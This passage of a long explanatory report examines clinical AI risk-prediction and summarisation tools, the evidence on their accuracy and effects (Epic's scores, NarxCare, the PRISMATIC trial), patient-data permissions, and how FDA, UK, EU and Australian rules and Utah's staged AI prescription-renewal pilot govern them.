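A language model can also read a patient's notes and pick out what a clinician should know before a visit. It usually produces no risk estimate and has no explicit threshold, so each summary either includes a fact or leaves it out. Omissions are therefore hard to notice. A clinician can check a statement in the summary against the chart, but would have to read the whole chart to find what the summary left out.

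More than 300 organisations were using Epic's summaries by August 2026. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that 68% of surveyed users said summaries covering notes from other organisations had highlighted information they would not otherwise have found. This is encouraging, but the survey was Epic's own, and users cannot report omissions they never noticed.

### How records mislead the software

Missing records can look like good health. Some UK Biobank participants had no linked hospital data for certain periods, and the model Delphi-2M learned from these gaps. Hospitals record 93% of diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood. The model predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times as high in people with other hospital data as in people without it. Part of this difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But a patient could also get a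 reassuring score because a hospital's records never arrived.

Cosmos combines records from 310 health systems, but it misses care that patients receive elsewhere. Epic's models can also process only a limited amount of history at once, so when a record is too long, the software drops the oldest part, along with details such as the patient's age and sex. People with long records often have the most illnesses, so this limit may matter most for the patients who most need a careful search.

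Small changes can disappear too, because Epic's models sort laboratory results into ranges. A fall in kidney function from 84 to 75 could look like no change if both results were in the same range.

Diagnosis codes partly reflect how clinicians and clerks fill in records. A doctor may enter the code for a disease when ordering a test to rule it out. For this reason, Waxler and colleagues counted a disease in their tests of early diagnosis only if its code appeared at two separate visits. Codes also change over time. Danish hospitals used an older classification before 1995, which the Delphi-2M team had to translate. If a clinic starts to code more thoroughly, its patients may suddenly appear sicker.

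Past treatment can mislead a model even when the records are complete. Suppose doctors treat almost everyone with very high blood pressure, and this prevents many strokes. A model trained on those records may learn that strokes are fairly uncommon in such patients, and underestimate the danger to someone who goes untreated. A program that searches for harm from medicines could also wrongly attribute heart attacks to heart drugs. People who take these drugs have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people with heart disease.

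Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes that doctors could act on. A model may correctly predict who will become ill without giving any information about which treatment would help.

### The arithmetic of a flag

Suppose a practice has 10,000 patients, 1% of whom will develop a certain condition in the next year. A tool flags 80% of the patients who will develop it (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 95% of those who won't (its specificity).

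| | Will develop the condition | Will not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or, in this case, will develop it. Here it is 80 ÷ 575, or about 14%. Most of the tool's flags are wrong, even though it correctly leaves 95% of healthy patients unflagged, because healthy patients outnumber those who will develop the condition by 99 to 1.

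If the flags arrive evenly through the year, the practice gets 11 a week. At 15 minutes each, they take nearly three hours. The first week's flags could take much longer, because the tool may flag hundreds of existing patients when first turned on.

A 14% predictive value can be useful. A flagged patient is 14 times as likely to develop the condition as the average patient, and staff would review about seven flags to find one true case. That may be an excellent use of time if the next step is a repeat blood test, but probably not if it is a biopsy or the withdrawal of a painkiller.

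If the condition were rarer and only 0.1% of patients developed it, the same tool would give the practice 8 true flags and about 500 false ones, and the predictive value would fall to 1.6%.

The practice can raise the threshold, but it will miss more patients. Suppose a stricter setting has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The practice gets about three flags a week, and a third of them are correct, but the tool misses 50 patients instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case causes and what happens to people after a false flag.

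### A good AUC with few useful flags

Epic's opioid risk score shows how a high AUC can conceal these trade-offs. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) covers 704,764 primary care patients at three American health systems, who were followed starting in 2021 and 2022 for an overdose or a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. The score's AUC was 0.815, which the researchers called excellent. But at the threshold for high risk, it identified only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had either outcome, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Of the patients it flagged, 6.9% had either outcome (the positive predictive value).

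The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a clinic using the score's high-risk label sees the flags from only one. A lower threshold would have caught more of these patients and produced more false flags. The existing flags were informative, since flagged patients had about 20 times the average risk. Some apparently false flags may have been correct, because patients with undiagnosed opioid use disorder counted as not having it. But a doctor who took the lack of a flag as a sign of safety would have been misled, because 92% of the patients who had the outcome were unflagged.

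In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that another of Epic's models, which warns hospitals about sepsis, missed about two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients while raising alerts for nearly a fifth of all admissions. Epic later revised the model, so those figures describe an older version. Both cases support the advice of Hooker and colleagues that health systems should test a vendor's model on their own patients before relying on it.

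### NarxCare and the use of scores to refuse treatment

Bamboo Health's NarxCare uses state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions to score a patient's overdose risk from 0 to 999. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 44 of 54 American prescription monitoring programmes reportedly used it. The public studies covered patients in only three states, and found the score somewhat predictive and about as good as simpler warning signs. As of 2023, nobody had tested whether using it helped patients.

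McElfresh and colleagues also found that NarxCare's user guides contradicted its marketing materials. The guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges, while the marketing materials presented the score as a way to raise awareness and not as a basis for clinical decisions.

Some clinicians appear to have treated a high score as a reason to refuse a drug. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain before a hip replacement in 2022. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her that he could not give her narcotics because her Narx Score was so high. Her account does not show whether the score was wrong, but even a correct estimate of overdose risk would not show that refusing treatment is safer than, say, a lower dose with closer follow-up. Patients who lose their prescription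 may turn to illegal drugs, which can be far more dangerous.

The Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration in 2023 to take NarxCare's software off the market. The agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, and was considering a second petition by March 2026. Lynn Webster, a senior fellow at the center, argues that Epic's opioid score poses another danger because it can falsely reassure clinicians about the many patients it labels low risk.

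McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, a tool that American veterans' hospitals use to estimate the risk of overdose and suicide. Providers are supposed to review the cases of patients in the highest risk group, and the screen lists steps that could make each patient safer. Researchers have used randomised designs to study STORM's effect on patients. Several of McElfresh's co-authors worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs STORM, so they were not neutral, but the team acknowledges that it predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white.

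### PRISMATIC: more admissions after risk prediction

PRISMATIC, a randomised trial of the PRISM score, tested whether risk prediction helps in ordinary general practice (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018, *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*). The trial followed 230,099 people at 32 practices in south Wales during 2013 and 2014. Every practice began without the software, and groups of practices then received it in random order.

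The trial's main outcome was emergency admissions, which practices hoped to prevent by finding high-risk patients early. Instead, admissions rose by 1%, and time in hospital and visits to emergency departments each rose by 3%. NHS costs rose by £76 per person per year, although PRISM itself cost 11 pence per person in its first year. Deaths did not differ, and patients in the survey reported slightly better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction.

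Poor prediction does not seem to explain the extra admissions. PRISM had an AUC of 0.749, similar to other tools, though it underestimated risk among the patients with the highest scores. During the trial, the Welsh scheme also paid practices to review high-risk patients. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores and payments together alerted staff to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have been good decisions.

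PRISM may not have caused the whole increase. Staff logged in only 260 times, although most practices also printed lists from the software. Much of the increase in outpatient visits was among lower-risk patients, whom staff had little reason to target. Each practice's months with PRISM also came after its months without it, so a general rise in NHS use could look like an effect of the software if the statistical adjustment for time was imperfect.

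The result for the highest-risk patients depends on the method of analysis. Their average number of emergency admissions was slightly lower with PRISM, at 3.30 a year compared with 3.48 without it. The increase appears only on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to people with many admissions. PRISMATIC is therefore better evidence that PRISM failed to reduce admissions than that it increased them.

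The scores also came without much help for the patients they identified. The protocol's theory was that each risk group needed a different kind of care, with individual case management for the top group. But the researchers left practices to decide how and when to use the scores, and a plan to give staff more access to community care teams was never carried out. According to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, a qualitative study of the same trial, the payment scheme required practices to list the 5% of patients at increased risk, review a tenth of that list and write management plans, which do little good if no service is available to carry them out.

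The NHS committed £480 million to a similar scheme in England from 2014 to 2017. More than 95% of practices took part, mostly using risk prediction tools. Snooks and colleagues note that a planned national evaluation never took place.

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 protocol, describes a randomised trial that will test overdose-risk flags at UPMC, an American health system with 181 primary care practices. The software recalculates each eligible patient's risk every week and flags patients above a fixed threshold. The team ran it silently for four months to check its calibration and fairness, then designed the trial to compare three groups of practices. The trial can show whether the flags change care, which Hooker and colleagues' earlier accuracy study of Epic's score could not do.

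### The family history in Utah

Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer at University of Utah Health, told FOX 13 about a case in which an AI tool searched a young patient's extensive record and flagged that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem.

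This story shows that such a tool can find an important fact in a long record and that the discovery can lead to treatment. The benefit to that patient may have been very large. A statistical risk score might not have produced the same warning, because the fact was about the patient's relatives and may have existed only in a written note.

One anecdote cannot show how often this happens. Hotaling told the story at the launch of a state programme to test clinical AI, where speakers were unlikely to mention the tool's failures. Perhaps the tool also raised hundreds of pointless warnings, or missed the same family history in another patient. A doctor who asked about the patient's family might have learned about the deaths anyway. To measure the tool's value, the hospital would need to count how many charts it searched, how many of its warnings were correct and how many changed treatment. Clinicians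 would also need to read a sample of charts in which the tool found nothing, and the hospital would need to compare its patients' results with those of similar patients whose doctors did not have the tool.

### What has to happen after a flag

Hotaling saw the warning and knew what to do next. He could check the history in one conversation, and heart specialists know how to investigate it. Most flags are less dramatic and easier to ignore, so a clinic needs to decide who receives each flag, how soon they must respond, and what they should do first before it turns the software on.

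For the woman with falling kidney function, the flag might go to the pharmacist on duty, who has five working days to phone her, ask about painkillers and arrange a repeat blood test. If the pharmacist is away, the flag goes to a named doctor, and it stays open until someone records what they found. Who should have this job depends on how the practice organises supervision, but assigning it to "the team" is a poor choice because everyone may assume that someone else has dealt with the flag.

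With a deadline, the practice can also see whether it has enough staff. If 11 flags arrive each week and the pharmacist has time for eight, 156 patients will be waiting after a year. The practice can then choose to add staff or raise the threshold. Without a deadline, it may not notice the backlog until one of those patients becomes seriously ill.

The first step should also suit the flag's predictive value. When six out of seven flags are false, that step should be cheap and safe, such as a phone call or a repeat test. A clinician can stop or change a drug once there is better evidence. NarxCare's critics fear that the score itself becomes the reason to refuse treatment instead.

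### Permission to use the records

Models trained on whole health histories need many records, and patients may not have known that anyone would use theirs this way. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained one such model, Foresight, on de-identified NHS data from about 57 million people in England, inside a secure NHS computing environment. This use of patient records led to a dispute in 2025. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* presents the model as a way to find where early treatment might save lives.

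The data included GP records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that NHS England had allowed these records to be used to train an AI model. The committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records as data controllers, and RCGP (2025) stressed that they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its agreed scope. NHS England paused the project, and its *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026.

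The dispute is largely about what counts as "Covid-19 research". NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic, which fits a broad reading of the term. But a model that predicts disease in general has many other uses, and a GP who agreed to share records during an emergency may not have agreed to those. Removing names from the records makes them safer to use, but it does not settle whether those uses are permitted. It also protects privacy imperfectly, since a long list of dated diagnoses may be unique to one person.

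Asking people first can bias the data a model learns from. Delphi-2M's training data came from volunteers, who were on average wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. A model trained on everyone's records could avoid much of that bias. Artificial records can help a little. When Shmatko and colleagues trained a version of Delphi-2M only on records that the original model had generated, its AUC was 0.74, nearly as good as the original's. But they still needed real people's records to build the original, and the artificial ones can reproduce its biases.

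The same argument is now under way over the Single Patient Record, a planned NHS system that would make records available across general practice, hospitals and community care (Pulse, 2026). Joined-up records could fill some of the gaps that cause errors in prediction models. The chair of the BMA's GP committee, Katie Bramall, objected that its English committee was not involved in discussions about who would have access or for what purposes. She wants patients to be able to see in the NHS App who has looked at their data and why.

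## How a tool can lawfully reach patients before trials

Medical device law and the rules on who may prescribe mainly determine whether a tool may be used on patients, even if its developers had permission to build it from patients' records. Neither generally requires a randomised trial first. A tool can lawfully reach patients before a trial if it passes a review that accepts weaker evidence, if the law exempts it from review, if a government suspends a rule, or if a regulator chooses not to enforce one.

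### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker then usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

Because the maker's intention matters, the same language model may count as a medical device when a company sells it for choosing antibiotics but not when the company sells it as a general chatbot. Martin and Létinier (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in personalized prescription*, describe a "grey zone" in which clinicians use general models without device oversight. They want regulators to treat all generative AI used in health as a medical device by default and allow general models only inside certified clinical products. Both work for Synapse Medicine, a French company that sells prescribing software and could benefit from such a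 rule.

FDA review doesn't guarantee a trial either. Many AI devices go through a pathway called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product works similarly to one already on the market. In *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Stewart, 2025), Ravi Parikh, a physician at Emory University who develops AI for prescribing decisions, says that approvals of AI devices tend to rest on old data from one or a few institutions. He also thinks that comparison with earlier devices is poorly suited to AI. A hospital may use a traditional device on one or two patients a day, but it can run an algorithm on every patient in the building, so a flaw that gets through review may affect far more people.

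### The four conditions for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA briefing, list them. They include administrative software, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support. Decision support qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

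1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

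Many ordinary prescribing checks qualify. FDA's current guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives as examples software that warns about drug interactions and software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient does not qualify, because its user is not a professional. A program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies also does not qualify if the doctor cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

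A company can decide for itself that its product qualifies. It may ask FDA for a ruling, but it doesn't have to.

The fourth condition therefore relies heavily on the doctor. FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. But the conditions set no minimum accuracy. Even a score like Epic's for opioid risk, which missed most of the patients it was meant to find, could in principle qualify if the maker disclosed this.

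The condition also concerns whether a doctor *can* review the basis for a recommendation, but a busy doctor may not do so. FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device partly because of the danger of automation bias. When asked at the briefing what usability testing would demonstrate adequate independent review, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations (transcript of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

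The same official said software built on a language model may meet the fourth condition. This seems most plausible when the software shows the guideline it applied and the test results it used, because a doctor can check both. A fluent explanation alone makes a weaker case, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that some of these limits had no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

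FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The four conditions are the same, because only Congress can change them. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease. FDA would still oversee the second program as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to check its reasoning.

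For a company, this is nearly as good as an exemption but less secure. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA can withdraw its leniency whenever it sees fit. A tool that a hospital had relied on for years could then need authorisation. The two lawyers welcome much of the new guidance, but they criticise FDA for issuing it without public comment and warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

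### When repeated measurements become a pattern

The first condition is the hardest to apply to longitudinal pattern detection. FDA defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a system that measures the body. Read literally, this definition could include the four yearly blood tests of the woman with falling kidney function. But FDA also says that separate measurements taken at particular moments, such as blood pressure at routine visits, generally do not form a pattern. Its examples suggest that the timing of measurements matters a great deal.

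| What the software analyses | How FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Daily blood results of a hospital patient, to suggest options for intravenous fluids | Exempt if it meets the fourth condition |
| Average daily steps of a patient with lung disease, to suggest follow-up options | Exempt if it meets the fourth condition |
| Repeated troponin blood tests over 24 hours, to estimate the size of a heart attack | A pattern, so a device |
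| Hourly pulse and oxygen readings, to detect deterioration | A pattern, so a device |
| Readings from a glucose monitor every 30 minutes, to detect low blood sugar | A pattern, so a device |

Troponin and kidney tests are both laboratory tests, so a program is not exempt from the first condition just because it reads laboratory results. FDA accepts that sampling runs on a continuum from a single sample to continuous sampling, and gives no number of hours at which a series becomes a pattern. Tests a year apart are probably safely short of a pattern, but a patient's blood results read every few hours after a change of drug probably would not be.

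Software that does not analyse a pattern can still be a device. One of FDA's examples is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings. It is a device because it gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions. An alarm for sepsis is a device for the same reasons. The kidney program has a better case for exemption, particularly if it offers the doctor a list of next steps, such as repeating the test, asking about painkillers or referring the patient to a specialist.

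The fourth condition is harder to meet for models trained on whole health histories. In one of FDA's examples, a program recommends follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose which information it used or which variables most influenced the result. FDA considers it a device. Along with a risk figure such as 7%, the maker of a model like Delphi-2M would need to show a doctor which of a patient's diagnoses raised the risk and by how much.

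Exempting slower tools makes sense, because a doctor has time to question them. But their mistakes can take years to become obvious, and the exemption does not require anyone to look for them.

### Utah's waiver of state rules

The exemption for decision support assumes that a professional makes the final decision. A tool that renews prescriptions by itself doesn't meet that assumption, and state laws also reserve prescribing for licensed people.

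In 2024, Utah passed SB 149, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the office waives particular state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions. The office grants each waiver under a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. Companies in any industry can apply, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The applicant submits a detailed deployment and safety plan, and the office vets it, monitors the test and reports its findings to the legislature.

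The office's agreement with Doctronic relaxes Utah's rules on professional licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

This route involves much closer supervision than the federal exemption. Doctronic must report every month, and the office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. A company selling exempt decision support has no comparable duty to FDA. But Utah did not require strong evidence before the launch. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician, told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on prescription refills up front and that it was mostly taking the company's word.

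The office can also choose whom to consult. It says several medical professionals rigorously reviewed the pilot and that it adopted many of their suggestions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It did invite the board to help assess the data and future proposals.

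### Why a state waiver may not be enough

Parikh and the law professors Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen set out the federal objections in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver does not automatically make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law.

They first argue that Doctronic's system is probably a medical device. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Utah to suspend the pilot, quotes this argument. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches the same conclusion from FDA guidance. The four conditions make this conclusion hard to dispute, because patients use the system directly and, once it works alone, no professional will review its recommendation before it takes effect. FDA's new leniency does not apply, because it covers only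 software intended for professionals.

Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That argument is good for doctors, whom states license, but less convincing for a product that does a doctor's work, because it could be subject to both state medical law and federal device law.

The second objection is that a prescription issued by an AI may not be valid. Under federal law, dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription is "misbranding", and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that AI prescribing could raise this problem. The statute requires a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke told Technology Networks most plainly means a licensed human physician.

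This objection is weak while a physician approves every renewal, but it becomes serious if the AI starts issuing renewals alone. Utah could answer that states decide who holds a medical licence, but its agreement with Doctronic suspends licensing rules. Being excused from needing a licence is arguably different from having one, so the waiver may not satisfy the federal requirement.

### How FDA has responded

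In January 2026 FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue fell outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. In July it told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Neither statement is a finding that the pilot is lawful.

Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that Doctronic needs authorisation. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it.

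Utah leaves the federal question to FDA. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told Politico that its philosophy was "to just take care of our side". FDA treats the pilot as outside its purview, so a system that may well be a device can operate without anyone testing it against the standards for devices. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh warn that nothing will happen unless FDA acts.

Pharmacies have to deal with the uncertainty in the meantime. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's newsletter, raises the question of whether a pharmacy in another state should honour a renewal that an AI issued under Utah's policy. Most state laws are written on the assumption that a human wrote the prescription, and pharmacists may not be able to tell that an AI was involved.

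### The federal bill and other states

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would remove the misbranding problem by allowing an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025. The AI would need authorisation from the state and approval, clearance or authorisation from FDA. Doctronic would therefore still need to take its system through FDA, a step the company appears to have skipped.

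The bill would not guarantee a trial, because it accepts 510(k) clearance and even emergency authorisation, which FDA can grant on limited evidence. For this reason, Parikh called the requirement for FDA approval "a little bit of a red herring". He wants a trial that randomly assigns whether patients receive drugs chosen by the AI. In the same February 2025 interview, ten months before Utah's pilot began, he said the technology described in the bill did not exist yet.

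The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where Schweikert's similar bills of 2021 and 2023 had died. The bill was still pending in 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

States have moved faster, though not all in the same direction. When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, Arizona and Texas already had AI sandboxes and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. By July, Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI, the Associated Press reported. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. A licence would answer the "licensed by law" objection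 better than a waiver, though a court could still decide that only a person can be a practitioner. A licence would not change whether the product is a device.

Oregon, by contrast, has tightened its rules on a narrower question, barring any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. A December 2025 executive order adds to the uncertainty by directing federal agencies to challenge state policies that obstruct a uniform national approach to AI. Quarles suggests that Utah's pilot may conflict with the order. That seems debatable, since the order mainly targets states that restrict AI, and Utah is relaxing its rules.

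### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies device regulations from 2002, which were based on older European law. These allow much decision-support software into the lowest risk class, where the maker declares compliance and no outside body checks it. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare.

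The MHRA also runs a sandbox, the AI Airlock, but it works differently from Utah's. Companies, regulators and the NHS use it to investigate problems that are hard to handle under existing rules, such as how to test a language model whose answers vary. Products that take part must still comply with device law, and taking part does not count as approval.

The European Union's written rules are stricter. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the second-lowest class, and is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product. The maker needs clinical evidence but does not always have to run a new trial.

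The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need review by a notified body. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until August 2028, a prescribing tool in Europe has to meet the device rules but not most of the AI Act's additional requirements.

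Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) exempts some decision-support software from registration under conditions similar to the American ones. It must not analyse images or signals from other devices, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Unlike in the United States, exempt software is still legally a device, so its maker must meet basic safety requirements and report serious problems.

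### A scribe that starts to suggest prescriptions

Suppose a clinic buys an ambient scribe to write up its consultations. After an update, the scribe also lists drugs that might suit the patient. After a later update, it fills in a single prescription for the doctor to approve. Each update may have changed the product's legal position, even though its name and button stayed the same.

| What the scribe does | United States | Britain | European Union | Australia |
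|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the notes | Usually not a device | Probably a device if it summarises with generative AI | Usually not a device | Outside the device rules |
| Lists suitable drugs, with reasons | Exempt if it meets the four conditions | A device, possibly in the lowest class | A device, class IIa or higher | A device, registered unless exempt |
| Fills in one prescription for approval | A device, but FDA may not enforce the rules if only one drug is appropriate | A device, possibly in the lowest class | A device, class IIa or higher | A device, registered unless exempt |

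How the American rules treat the scribe depends heavily on how it presents its advice. A doctor treating newly diagnosed high blood pressure can often choose between several suitable drugs. If the scribe lists them and explains why each might suit the patient, it may be exempt. If it fills in a prescription for amlodipine, it is probably a device that FDA would still expect to oversee, because it gives one answer when several would be suitable. This distinction fits the concern that a drafted prescription becomes the default.

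Another update could bring the scribe under device law without any mention of drugs. Turning speech into text is ordinary record-keeping, but FDA officials said at the March briefing that software analysing the characteristics of a patient's voice to make recommendations about mental illness would probably fail the first two conditions. A scribe updated to detect signs of depression in a patient's tone would probably fail them too.

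British medical device rules may apply to an AI scribe from the start. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England distinguishes a plain transcript, which a clinician can easily check, from a summary written by generative AI, which it considers likely to make the scribe a medical device. This distinction is sensible because a summary can leave out an allergy. In practice, though, a device in the lowest class may need little more than its maker's own declaration.

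In Europe, a company's obligations change most when its scribe first suggests treatment, because the company then needs a notified body's assessment. This can take many months, so the company might hold the feature back or release it in other countries first.

In 2025 Australia's medical device regulator, the TGA, found that some AI scribes were proposing diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not mentioned. This made the scribes medical devices, and the TGA said that companies might be supplying them unlawfully. It began checking whether these products complied, but by the time a regulator checks, clinicians may have been using the new function for months.

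The clinic is often better placed to notice a new clinical function, because it sees what the software does each day. It could require the supplier to announce any such function in advance and keep it switched off until someone has established its legal status and tested it. Without such an agreement, the clinic may learn of the function only when a suggested prescription appears on a doctor's screen.

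## Releasing a tool in stages: the Utah pilots

In a staged release, a tool is allowed to do more on its own as evidence about it accumulates. The regulator first restricts the formulary, the list of medicines the tool may handle, so that early mistakes are less likely to do serious harm. At first, a clinician reviews the tool's decisions before they take effect. In the next stage, every decision is reviewed afterward, and in the last stage, only a sample is. Before each reduction in human review, the tool must meet a condition fixed in advance, called a gate.

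Utah has approved four pilots in which AI renews or issues prescriptions under rules of this kind. Doctronic's pilot came first and has drawn most of the criticism.

### From a request to the pharmacy

Doctronic's terms are public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a signed contract despite its title. State officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025 for 12 months.

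Suppose the 78-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner rivaroxaban asks the service for a renewal. After confirming her identity and reading the photograph of her old label, the service must query Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between prescribers and pharmacies. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over the case. This check should catch a cardiologist's decision to lower her dose, but it could easily miss a decision to stop the drug, because the doctor may tell only the patient.

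The chatbot then takes a history. It confirms the drug and dose, and asks why she takes it, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or recent illnesses. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, and whether she has had the monitoring tests the drug requires. The original agreement did not require the service to see the test results.

If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. It must escalate the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

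### A list of 192 medicines

The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries in nine classes and contains no controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Most entries are common long-term medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but a few carry much greater risks. The original list included five drugs that prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

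Some drugs on the list don't suit routine renewal, including benzonatate, a cough medicine, and ketorolac, a painkiller whose American labelling limits treatment to five days. A 30-day renewal of ketorolac tablets would almost certainly be a mistake. The list gives each drug's name and use but not its dose or form, so patients depend on other rules in Doctronic's software to prevent such a renewal.

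Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the formulary before the launch, and the state removed several riskier drugs on their advice. The review left flecainide on the formulary, and the state removed it only after the service had launched.

### What the 250 reviews cover

Press reports differed on how long physicians would approve every renewal in advance. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 in each category of medicine, and a random 10% after that.

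The signed agreement supports the Tribune's total, although it counts patients and the Tribune counted prescriptions. A physician must approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune's account left out the 1,000 patients.

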